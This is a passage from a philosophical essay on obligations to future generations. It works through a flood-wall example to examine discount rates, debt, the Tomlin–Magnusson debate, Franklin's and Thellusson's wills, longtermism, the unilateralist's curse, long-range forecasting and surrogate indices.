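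Other economists think that Stern's rate has absurd results. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, imagines scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce the world's output by 0.01 per cent every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that, on the Review's assumptions, it would be worth paying about 7 trillion dollars today, or 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, to remove it. This is a good warning, but the result depends on the damage lasting forever. If later years count almost as much as the present, a tiny loss repeated for thousands of years adds up to an enormous one. The wall prevents a single loss of 20 million, so Nordhaus's example is a weak reason to doubt it.

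Nordhaus prefers discount rates consistent with the market, and he and Martin Weitzman have accused Stern of imposing his own ethics on everybody else. They have a point, because market rates show how willing people are to give up money now for money later. But when the pensioner saves for her old age, she is weighing her own present against her own future, so her savings don't show how much she values a stranger's life in 2126. Greaves also mentions the reply that a report like Stern's contributes to democratic debate and that voters are free to reject it.

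Market returns matter more when the council has an alternative investment. If it could earn 4 per cent a year after inflation, 1 million would grow to about 50 million by 2126, enough to repair the damage and have 30 million left. The investment would then be better than the wall, provided no one would drown without the wall. This would not show that the wall is worse than spending the money on a festival this summer. The investment would also require that no one spend the fund for a century.

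A single rate can also hide differences in who pays and what they lose. The equation uses average consumption, but the pensioner may be poor and the houses behind the wall may belong to rich people, in which case their gain should count for less than it does in the equation. It should count for more if rich residents pay the tax and the flood would ruin poor tenants. If marshes become rarer while everything else becomes cheaper, the loss of one may matter more in 2126 than it does now, and the council should not discount it at the same rate as carpets and cars.

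### Leaving the bill to later residents

Borrowing might not be fairer than taxing the pensioner, because the people who use the wall might not be the ones who repay the loan. If the council takes out an ordinary thirty-year loan, taxpayers will have repaid it by 2056, and many of them will get no more from the wall than she does. The debt reaches the residents of 2126 only if later councils keep renewing it.

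If the debt reaches later residents, it will bind them more tightly than the wall does, because lenders can sue a town that stops paying. Thomas Jefferson thought one generation had no right to bind another in this way. In a 1789 letter, he calculated that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that they could not rightly make a debt last longer than that.

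Some economists have denied that public debt burdens later generations at all. Abba Lerner argued that when a country borrows from its own citizens, later taxpayers repay later bondholders, so the money stays within one generation, and the cement and labour the loan pays for come from the present. James Buchanan replied in 1958 that the bondholders chose to lend and received something in return, while the taxpayers who repay them had no choice. Buchanan seems right about consent, even if Lerner is right about the country's total wealth. Lerner's argument applies less well to a town, which would probably borrow from people who live elsewhere.

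Nozick thought nobody may give people a benefit and then demand payment. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines someone who throws books into people's houses and sends them a bill. Even if they enjoy the books, they owe nothing. In another case, neighbours set up a loudspeaker and take turns providing entertainment for a day. A man who has enjoyed it from his window may still refuse to give up a day when his turn comes.

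These examples are good, but they involve books and entertainment, which can wait until someone asks for them. Civil-law courts let a neighbour who urgently repairs an absent owner's roof recover the cost from the owner, and philosophers have looked for a similar exception for people too young to agree.

### Do grown children owe for their upbringing?

Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, argues that grown children may owe part of what it cost to raise them. Most writers had assumed that the cost should fall on parents, who chose to have children, or on society, which will benefit from another generation of workers. Tomlin points out that children benefit from their upbringing more than anyone else does.

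Tomlin compares children to people trapped in a machine that has taken away their ability to make decisions, as in the film *The Matrix*. Rescuing them is expensive and nobody can ask them first, but it seems reasonable to ask them to help with the cost once they are free. A hairdresser who trimmed their hair while they were trapped could not bill them, because a haircut is not essential and could have waited. Tomlin concludes that a person can owe something for a benefit she never requested if it is necessary for an acceptable life, she was unavailable to consent, and waiting until she could was impossible or unreasonable.

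Tomlin argues that the people who provided the benefit may not profit from it, so the most they can claim in total is what it cost or what it was worth to the recipients, whichever is lower. Each child doesn't have to repay her own costs either. A girl with a serious illness is expensive to raise, and it would be unfair to charge her more for it. Tomlin suggests that society could advance the money for all children and divide the repayments fairly among them as adults.

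The residents of 2126 might meet his conditions if the wall saves them from drowning and has to be built before they are born. If it only prevents minor flood damage, they owe nothing under this argument. The limit on what they owe also affects the loan, because at 4 per cent interest the debt would grow beyond the 20 million the wall was worth to them. The council would have to pay the rest from another source.

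Tomlin's argument gives the council another reason to tax the pensioner. If adults may owe something for benefits they received as children, she may owe something for the drains that earlier taxpayers funded, which protected her from cholera. She cannot repay people who have died, but she can help provide similar benefits for later residents. Tomlin accepts that immigrants would owe less under his view, because another society paid for their childhoods. A pensioner who moved to the town at sixty could therefore argue that she should pay less.

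Magnusson (2018), in *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View*, replies that parents cannot charge a child for meeting needs that the parents created. He imagines Alice, a retired pilot who uses her helicopter to rescue hikers trapped by an avalanche and then asks them to share the cost, which seems reasonable. Alan, another retired pilot, sets off the avalanche so that he can be a hero by rescuing the hikers, and they owe him nothing. Magnusson thinks that parents are more like Alan, because they create a needy child to have the experience of raising her.

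Tomlin had anticipated part of this objection and thought his argument would survive as long as parents do not harm their children by creating them. The hikers were safe before Alan interfered, while a child did not exist before her parents conceived her. Magnusson answers that harm is not what matters. Even if the hikers ended up happier because the experience brought them closer together, they would not have to pay Alan. They needed rescuing only because he had exposed them to a serious danger, so he had to get them out of it.

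Magnusson's argument is a strong objection to parents who want their money back, but Tomlin's preferred lender is society, which did not conceive the child. Suppose Alan causes an avalanche and Alice rescues the hikers caught in it. She has a good claim to be paid, but it would be odd for her to bill the hikers while Alan is still around. Society can likewise ask for its money back, but Magnusson's argument suggests it should ask the parents first.

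The same reasoning applies to the wall. If the flood would have come anyway, the council is like Alice and may have a case for leaving part of the bill to the people the wall protects. If the town's own drainage works have made the river dangerous, the council is like Alan, and the people who benefited from the drainage should pay. Magnusson thinks such charges are most defensible when people voluntarily accept the benefit. A levy on people who choose to buy houses behind the wall would therefore be easier to justify than a debt that also falls on those who were born there.

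### Franklin's two hundred years

An agent who spends her own money avoids most of these problems, because she has agreed to pay. Benjamin Franklin is the most famous example. In 1789, the year before he died, he amended his will to leave £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship and wanted to set up in business. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the loan each year, and the cities would lend out the repayments.

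Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century, when it would reach £4,061,000. He left £1,061,000 of this to the city and £3 million to the state, "not presuming to carry my views farther". His arithmetic is sound, since money invested at 5 per cent grows to about 131 times its original value in a century.

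Franklin's funds grew less than he had hoped. Apprenticeship declined, some borrowers did not repay, and the managers had to find other uses for the money. After the first century, Boston had about 390,000 dollars and Philadelphia about 90,000, compared with the roughly 580,000 he had expected for each. Boston's fund had grown by about 4.6 per cent a year and Philadelphia's by about 3 per cent, a small difference that left Boston with more than four times as much. By 1990, when the trusts ended, Boston's fund held nearly 5 million dollars and Philadelphia's a little over 2 million. The £4,061,000 that Franklin had projected would have been about 18 million dollars at the exchange rate of his day, when a dollar bought far more.

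Franklin's plan was still generous and fairly successful, and it helped people along the way. He gave £2,000, but most of the growth he planned was to come from interest paid by tradesmen. They had agreed to their loans, unlike taxpayers in 2126 who inherit a debt.

### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797 and left more than £600,000 to grow untouched until all his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons alive at his death had died. The fortune would then go to the senior male descendants of his three sons. He left his wife and children much smaller sums. People at the time estimated that the fund might reach £14 million or more and worried that it would make one family dangerously powerful.

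His family challenged the will, but the House of Lords upheld it in 1805. Parliament had already passed the Accumulations Act 1800 to prevent anyone from copying him. The Act limited how long a person could require income to be saved, usually to 21 years after his death. It did not apply to Thellusson's will. The last of the named descendants died in 1856, and after nearly sixty years of lawsuits and expenses, the heirs received little more than he had left.

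Thellusson's money was his own, and he could have spent it all during his lifetime. The case for limiting what he could do with it after his death is that living trustees have to follow his instructions and judges have to enforce them, even when his grandchildren need the money and circumstances have changed. It is reasonable for the living to decide how long they will do this. Thellusson's eventual heirs might have been grateful for £14 million, but the people who had to wait for it were already alive and could object.

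The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 has since relaxed the rule for private families in England and Wales. It lets most new private trusts save their income for up to 125 years but generally restricts charities to 21. A trust for a rich man's great-grandchildren can therefore save for longer than a charity that funds a town's flood defences. This looks backwards if we care about future people in general, but charities receive tax relief, and the public has an interest in seeing them use the money.

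A resident who pays for the wall today avoids the limits on accumulation, because she leaves no fund for anyone to guard. She would still need the council's permission to dig up the riverbank. If the law lets her deduct the gift from income taxed at 40 per cent, she pays only 600,000 of the cost, and other taxpayers, including the pensioner, make up the remaining 400,000.

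## Does a large expected benefit give permission by itself?

A donor who pays for the whole wall herself, and claims no tax relief, takes nothing from the pensioner. If she thinks the wall will do a lot of good, she may wonder why she needs any other justification. Some donors choose all their projects by expected value. They multiply the good a project would do by the chance that it will work, and fund the project with the highest result.

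### The case for doing without a mandate

Consequentialists judge an act by how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. On this view, the reason to pull a child out of a pond is that she will otherwise drown, and it is just as strong if she is unconscious and cannot ask for help. Requests are still useful because they show what people want. If nobody can ask the residents of 2126, the donor knows less about what they want, but she still has the same reason to help them, and they have not asked her to leave them without a wall either.

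Longtermists add that the number of future people makes some of these benefits enormous. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) gives the usual argument. Wellbeing matters whenever it occurs, so we should not discount it much merely for being in the future. There may be a vast number of future people, and we can sometimes predictably improve their lives. The paper cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that, if humanity stays on Earth, we should expect about 100 trillion future people, more than 10,000 for each person alive today. Estimates that allow for space settlement or digital minds are much higher, though the paper warns against trusting the exact figures.

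Suppose the donor gives 1 million dollars to research on preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity. If this lowers the chance of extinction by only one in 100 billion, the expected benefit is 100 trillion lives divided by 100 billion, or 1,000 lives. The same sum spent on vitamin A supplements for poor children would save about 333 lives, according to a charity evaluator's estimate used in Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The research has about three times the expected benefit, although it will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

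Non-consequentialists can also find this troubling because, as Schmidt and Barrett point out, the argument requires only a weighty duty to do good, which could exist alongside other duties.

### From a reason to a permission

Most people think the duty to do good has limits. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Philosophers call such a limit a constraint. It rules out a way of producing a benefit even when the benefit is real.

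The donor breaks no obvious constraint by spending her own money, but her researchers might break one. If they make a virus more infectious in order to study it, they expose people living near the laboratory to the risk that it will escape. Shiffrin's islander had a complaint about his broken arm even though he kept the gold. The laboratory's neighbours have a stronger complaint, because most of the expected benefit goes to other people.

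Longtermists can reply that high enough stakes override constraints. Even Nozick, who thought property rights were very strong, left open whether people might violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horrors". Schmidt and Barrett set out the argument, adapted from Greaves and MacAskill: when the stakes are very high, consequences largely decide what institutions should do, and the stakes are very high whenever institutions significantly affect the far future. Consequences should therefore largely decide what institutions do in those cases.

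The first step seems plausible because we think of emergencies in which disaster is likely. A firefighter may break down the door of a house full of smoke. If there were one chance in 100 billion that somebody in an ordinary house was making a virus that would end the human race, breaking down the door would be worth 1,000 lives on the donor's figures, but few people would let the firefighter do it for that reason.

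Emergencies are also exceptional, whereas the number of people who might live in the future is always large. If that number were enough to suspend a constraint, officials could suspend it every day. Nick Bostrom has asked whether worldwide surveillance might be necessary if people became able to build devastating weapons at home. Good evidence of such a threat might justify some very intrusive measures, but the number of people who might live later is not evidence that the threat exists.

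### Very weak claims

Emma Curran, a moral philosopher, objects to the way longtermists add benefits together. She draws on Scanlon's view that we should compare people's claims one at a time. In Scanlon's example, a technician, Jones, is trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

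Curran argues that longtermist projects typically give each future person a very weak claim to help, because the project is so unlikely to make a difference to that person. Each person who might benefit from the donor's research has, at best, a one in 100 billion chance of doing so, which gives them a much weaker claim than a patient who will die next week without an operation. If we may not add the weak claims together, having 100 trillion of them doesn't strengthen the case for the research. People who never exist because humanity died out may have no claim at all, and Schmidt and Barrett find it hard to see whom we would have treated unjustly in that case.

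Comparing individual claims can seem to ignore serious dangers. Suppose a water company uses a cheap chemical that gives each of its 60 million customers one chance in a million of dying. Each customer has only a small complaint in advance, but about 60 of them will die. A defender of Scanlon's approach can answer that we should consider the claims people will have afterwards, some of which will be very strong. This answer doesn't help the donor. Her research will save everyone or nobody, so there is only one chance in 100 billion that anyone will ever have such a strong claim.

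Some philosophers who accept that enough broken legs could outweigh a death may still deny that any number of chances this small could. Curran's objection therefore seems strong against tiny chances of preventing extinction, but it hardly affects the case for the wall. If a resident of 2126 would have one chance in 50 of drowning without the wall, her claim alone may outweigh the pensioner's claim to keep 100.

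### When voters refuse

Schmidt and Barrett argue that longtermism suits institutions better than individuals. A government has a much larger chance of affecting the future than a donor does, so it does not have to gamble on tiny probabilities. We also expect a government to be impartial, whereas we let people favour their friends and families. But a government takes its money by force, so it needs a kind of justification that a donor does not.

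Schmidt and Barrett consider theories on which a legitimate state needs its citizens' consent, a fair democratic procedure, or laws that every reasonable citizen could accept. Citizens do not generally vote for longtermist priorities or agree with them, so a government that pursued them anyway would seem to lack legitimacy.

One way to reduce the conflict is to choose policies that also help the living. Schmidt and Barrett cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most longtermist measures against extinction and similar catastrophes can compete under rich countries' cost-benefit standards, even if we count only people now alive. They also cite a survey by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, in which most legal professionals and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. A government could probably win support for some pandemic research on this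 basis. But someone who says in a survey that the law should do more has not agreed to a particular tax, and the interests of living people do not justify the extra spending that depends on counting the 100 trillion.

Ross Mittiga argues that legitimacy depends on how much danger a society is in. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments used emergency powers that would normally be illegitimate, and Mittiga thinks climate change might justify similar powers. A longtermist could extend this to any threat to the far future. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that many theorists would agree. Few people think a state can gain legitimacy by doing enough good, even though it can lose legitimacy by behaving very badly. They add that longtermists should fear a government that declares a permanent emergency, because it might entrench itself for centuries.

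More radically, a longtermist might say that no state is legitimate unless it looks after the long-term future. The council's right to govern would then depend on calculations that its citizens dispute. But one of the main things we want from a legitimate government is a way to make decisions despite such disputes.

Schmidt and Barrett also discuss John Halstead's claim that nearly all major theories of democracy let results outweigh fair procedure when the moral stakes are high enough. If the stakes of long-term decisions are always that high, democracy would be valuable in those decisions only for its results. Schmidt and Barrett think democracy's results are fairly good. Authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, and a study by Roman Krznaric found that more democratic countries tend to do better at pursuing long-run goals. Even experts may be bad at predicting the far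 future, which is a reason to consult many different people.

Schmidt and Barrett conclude that the conflict is less clear than it first looks, and they seem right that longtermists have good reasons to support democracy. The pensioner's narrower question is whether the council may fund the research after losing a vote on it. If the council holds votes because democracies usually decide well, it can hardly ignore a lost vote whenever its own calculations favour a different decision.

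### Could better judgement give someone authority?

Joseph Raz's account of authority may seem more helpful to the council because it does not require consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that a person normally has authority over someone who would better follow the reasons she already has by obeying him than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a tourist on a glacier wants to avoid the crevasses, and she will avoid more of them by obeying her guide. The guide's order then replaces her own weighing of the reasons. Raz later added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself, so the guide has authority over her route but not over whom she marries.

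On this account, the council has little authority over the residents of 2126, because they will probably know their river too well to benefit from obeying the council's permanent building ban.

The council has a better case for authority over the pensioner. If she has a reason to help protect later residents, she may do better by paying a competent council's tax than by acting alone, because the council can work out how high the wall should be and organise 10,000 people to pay their shares, and she cannot. But this depends on her having that reason. If she has no duty to pay for tiny chances of enormous benefits, ordering her to pay for them does not help her follow her own reasons. Raz's account therefore cannot settle the dispute with the longtermist. The guide has a record of bringing clients back alive, but no council has a record of preventing human extinction, so it is also hard to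 show that the council would choose well.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall has a more general objection. You might save more for retirement by obeying a financial expert than by making your own decisions. That is a good reason to take her advice, but it does not give her a right to command you. Likewise, the engineer from the next town has no right to command the residents just because he knows more about rivers than the whole council. Raz could answer that the engineer cannot get 10,000 taxpayers to act together. This is true, but the council can do so largely because the residents already accept it as their council.

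### Not knowing which way the effects go

All these arguments assume that someone can estimate the benefit. The philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The bandit could not have known this. Since small events change who is born, most of what we do may have large effects that we cannot foresee.

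Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that ignorance of an act's long-term effects is often harmless. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might leaving her on the kerb. If we have no reason to think either is more likely to, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

Hilary Greaves was mainly worried about what she called complex cluelessness, in which we have particular reasons to expect both good and bad effects but do not know how to weigh them. For example, a charity that prevents malaria deaths may also change the population's size, which could help or harm later people. We cannot assume that these effects cancel out just because we are unsure about them.

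The wall raises the same difficulty. It may protect the town from small floods while encouraging thousands of people to move into the path of a large one. An engineer can partly estimate that risk because she knows how high the river rises and how many houses would fit behind the wall. The donor's research is harder to judge, since it might lead to a vaccine or help someone make a more dangerous virus. If the donor cannot tell which effect is larger, the 100 trillion people do not help her decide, because their number multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

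### Tarsney's fading influence

Tarsney examines a related worry, that even a successful project may not make a lasting difference. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on vitamin A produces 10,000 years of healthy life, assuming 30 years for each life saved. Spending it on pandemic research slightly raises the chance that humanity will survive the next thousand years.

He makes this increase very small to be hard on longtermism. He assumes that everyone alive, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of survival by 1 percentage point. One million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. This is one five-hundredth of the one in 100 billion in the donor's calculation.

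Later events, which Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, could then cancel the benefit. Humanity might survive the next thousand years but die out soon afterwards, so the research would have achieved little. Or humanity might die out and another intelligent species might take its place, so the research would have mattered less than it seemed. If such events happen at a rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so the expected influence of the research fades over time.

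If humanity stays on Earth and each year contains 6 billion years' worth of healthy life, the expected benefit is roughly

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000 ÷ *r*

years of healthy life. This is more than 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or about one event in 80 million years. Tarsney's other model assumes that people eventually settle other stars. The value at stake then grows with the volume of space they occupy, and the research beats vitamin A whenever *r* is below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years. The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of the value of vitamin A.

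| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

The results depend heavily on *r*, and nobody knows what it is. Tarsney therefore thinks we should spread our confidence over many possibilities. He gives space settlement at least one chance in 1,000 and, if it happens, gives at least one chance in 1,000 to a rate of one event in a million years or less. Even if he assumes a rate of one event in 1,000 years in all other cases, the research is still worth about 47 times as much as vitamin A.

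But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario that Tarsney gives one chance in a million. Even in that scenario, the money has only 2 chances in 100 trillion of making the difference, so the combined chance is about one in 50 quintillion. He says that less pessimistic assumptions would make the case much less dependent on such tiny chances. For example, if the research were 5,000 times as effective and Earth supported 100 times as much wellbeing, the research would beat vitamin A without any space settlement as long as *r* stayed below about 0.006.

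Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of predicting the far future is serious but "not fatal" to longtermism. People who are willing to maximise expected value should still be longtermists, though perhaps on a scale of thousands or millions of years instead of billions. People who distrust tiny probabilities of enormous benefits still have a reason to object. Schmidt and Barrett illustrate the objection with a choice between saving 100 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. Expected value favours the gamble by ten to one.

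Tarsney assumes that we should maximise expected wellbeing, so his result does not show whose money the council may use. The donor may reasonably gamble her own million, but it would be much harder to explain to the pensioner why she must take the same gamble.

His model gives a more favourable result for the wall, which has to matter for only a century. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the town moves uphill or that a later council builds its own wall anyway. The chance that today's wall still makes a difference in 2126 is then about 37 per cent, and the expected saving falls from 20 million to a little over 7 million. The council would have to discount this sum too, but the calculation uses probabilities that an engineer and a planner could discuss sensibly.

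### One optimist is enough

Even if the donor's estimate is honest and careful, she may be the wrong person to rely on it. Suppose five landowners each own part of the riverbank, and any of them could pay for a wall that would change the river for everyone. They all want what is best for the town. The wall would do more harm than good, and its true value is −1. Each landowner's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1.

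A landowner will wrongly favour the wall if his error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all five correctly reject it is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them builds the wall is 58 per cent. With ten landowners, it would be 82 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each act alone, one of them can do harm even if nobody is selfish and their estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic person decides. It gives the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who was one of many people who could have introduced rabbits to Australia. He introduced a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm, and they became a disastrous pest.

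One of the three kinds of remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for people to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts, although this may be slow and may not produce agreement. Another, for people who cannot talk, is for each to ask what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In a version of their model where good and bad projects are equally common, two people acting separately should each go ahead only if their own estimate of the project's value is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

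The third remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but defer to others on whether to act. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, act only if they think they would win one. When American microbiologists became worried about recombinant DNA in 1974, they agreed to stop the research until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

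With the landowners' figures, a majority of the five would wrongly favour the wall only about 3 per cent of the time. This gives a consequentialist donor a good reason to seek other people's agreement, even if she doesn't think she needs their permission. The vote helps much less if the landowners have all read the same mistaken report, because their errors are no longer independent.

A way of making decisions can also reduce error without giving anyone the authority to act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards action. In the landowners' case, this would cut the chance of a mistake from 58 to 16 per cent, but it would not give the tallest landowner the right to charge the pensioner.

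### The opposite mistake

If the donor acted only when everybody agreed, one person's mistake could block a good project. If the wall is worth +1 and any of the five landowners can block it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 58 per cent. With 20 vetoes, a good wall would be built only about 3 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", and mention the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, any of whom can block a resolution. MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, calls it the bureaucrat's curse. Someone with a veto should therefore be slower to use it when everyone else supports the project.

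*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that people who acted alone have usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle throughout history might not have made things better. They suggest that we may remember successes more easily than failures, and that other pressures may have made people too reluctant to act alone.

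Tubman is a poor counterexample because the slaveholders she defied were not trying to promote the common good. Semmelweis is a better one because his colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live, yet many rejected his advice to wash their hands.

How much the unilateralist's curse matters depends partly on what happens after the first person acts. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should usually pass it on for further testing, because the later stages are designed to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and poorly regulated activities, where society has fewer ways to catch a mistake.

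By this reasoning, the donor can safely rely on her own optimism when she pays for a design of the wall, since engineers, planners and the council will examine the design before anyone starts digging. She should be much more reluctant to pay for experiments that make a virus more infectious, because a single escape could spread it around the world before anyone else could object.

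## What can replace checking when the results come after everyone involved has died?

Engineers can reject a bad design for the flood wall before anyone starts digging, but the test that matters comes in 2126, when the councillors and the pensioner will be dead. The council still has partial substitutes for a full check. It could test its forecasters on questions that will be answered sooner, or watch for early signs that the wall is working. It could promise officials a reward that depends on what people think of them in thirty years, or ask someone to argue as a resident of 2126. It could also build something later residents can undo.

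### Forecasters with a record

If nobody can check an engineer's prediction for 2126, the council can look at how her other predictions turned out. Few old long-range forecasts help with this, though. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy found that many are too imprecise to score. Others depend on figures that governments may have stopped collecting reliably.

One set of forecasts was precise enough to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about twenty countries was to set off a test explosion and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change. The last outcomes were known in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate the forecasts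 were.

They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25. The forecasters also had two tougher benchmarks to beat. One always predicted no change, and the other assigned every country the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance.

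| | Specialists | Other forecasters | True frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

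The nuclear specialists did well. At 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72 per cent to the changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. On borders, specialists were no better than anyone else, and at 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than if they had used the true frequency of change as their forecast for every case.

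This is better than many sceptics expected, but the study was small and its questions were favourable, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. Only 4 of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so all the successful predictions of change were about those three countries.

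History also happened only once. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others on that question, because they had thought war less likely. A forecaster may have a good record because she understands the world, or because the disaster she thought unlikely has not happened yet.

Nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts a century ahead. Tetlock and colleagues projected from their curves that border forecasts would become no better than always saying 50 per cent soon after the fiftieth year, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a hundred. But this assumes that accuracy keeps declining in the same way, and always saying 50 per cent is easy to beat when events are rare. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance of a nuclear war by 2097. The specialists' average was 40 per cent and the others'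 was 42, so knowing which group had the better record hardly changes the estimate.

The council could still ask its engineer to predict the river's highest level each winter and score her predictions for ten years. That would expose a careless engineer, but not one who understands today's river and misjudges how the climate will change it. The council can also check her arithmetic immediately. If the river has a 1 per cent chance of topping the bank in any year, and the years are independent, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a century. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who saw some risk in the first five years did not raise their estimates enough for longer periods.

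### Early signs of a late result

Companies have a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. They want to know whether a change will keep customers for years, but they have only a few weeks to test it. Many use a surrogate index, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run measures and background facts about the people concerned.

Suppose a charity tutors a randomly chosen group of eight-year-olds and wants to know how this will affect their earnings at forty. Older records show that children who scored ten points higher on a reading test at eight earned, on average, 4 per cent more at forty. The charity finds that tutoring raises scores by five points, so it can predict 32 years in advance that tutoring will raise earnings by 2 per cent. In practice it would combine many early measures, such as attendance and arithmetic, into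 an index.

The most important assumption, called surrogacy, is that once we know a child's early results and background, knowing whether she had a tutor doesn't help predict her later earnings. If tutoring also raises her earnings by giving her confidence that the tests don't measure, the assumption fails and the index omits part of the benefit. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions. The experiment must compare similar children, and early results must predict earnings for today's children as they did for the children in the older records. The last assumption may not hold, because the children in those records were eight in the last century, when reading well could lead to different jobs, such as typing.

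Hidden causes can also mislead. Ambitious parents may raise both a child's test scores and her later salary, so the older records will make the scores look more valuable than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can lead companies to overestimate long-term benefits. In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, the early measure improves while the late outcome gets worse.

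The wall could produce this paradox if it stopped small floods but drew thousands of people into the path of a large one. A council that counted only small floods would think the wall was a success. The number of small floods fails as a surrogate because the wall also affects later damage through the number of houses. Adding the number of houses to the index would help, but someone would first have to realize that it matters.

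The evidence from business is encouraging. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) combined early measures into an index to estimate how discounts would affect a newspaper's subscriber revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, the researchers could not distinguish the index's estimates from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. Using only the first six months' revenue to choose who got discounts did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing policy, so it mattered how they combined the early measures.

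*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the surrogate index's predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with actual results after 63 days. The predictions and the results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time, but the index missed between a fifth and a third of the changes worth launching.

In these studies "long term" means two months or a year and a half, so the researchers could wait to see whether they were right. To build an index for the wall, the council would need records of walls from the 1920s, including measurements engineers took in the walls' first ten years. The old walls would also have to be a good guide to new ones, which is doubtful if rain is getting heavier.

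Rewarding people for the early measure can make it a worse predictor. Tutors paid for each point may drill children for the test, like the mother who was paid for her son's spelling scores. Scores might then rise by ten points, and the index would predict 4 per cent higher earnings, even though the children read hardly any better. The index relies on a link between scores and earnings among children whose tutors had no reason to inflate the scores. In Atlanta, where test results affected teachers' bonuses and careers, state investigators concluded in 2011 that 178 teachers and principals had taken part in cheating.

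A council can reduce the temptation by using many measures, changing them without warning, or keeping those who measure separate from those who are paid. It is safest to use the index to learn about the wall and not to base payments on it.

### Rewards that depend on later judges

Another approach is to wait for better evidence and pay officials then. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, imagine a second chamber of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. Most of its members would be citizens chosen by lot, and no law could pass without the chamber's agreement. Decades after members left, their pensions would rise or fall with how well they had done. The pensions could depend on the opinion of whoever sat in the chamber by then, or on measurable targets, which brings back the problem of people aiming only to meet the targets.

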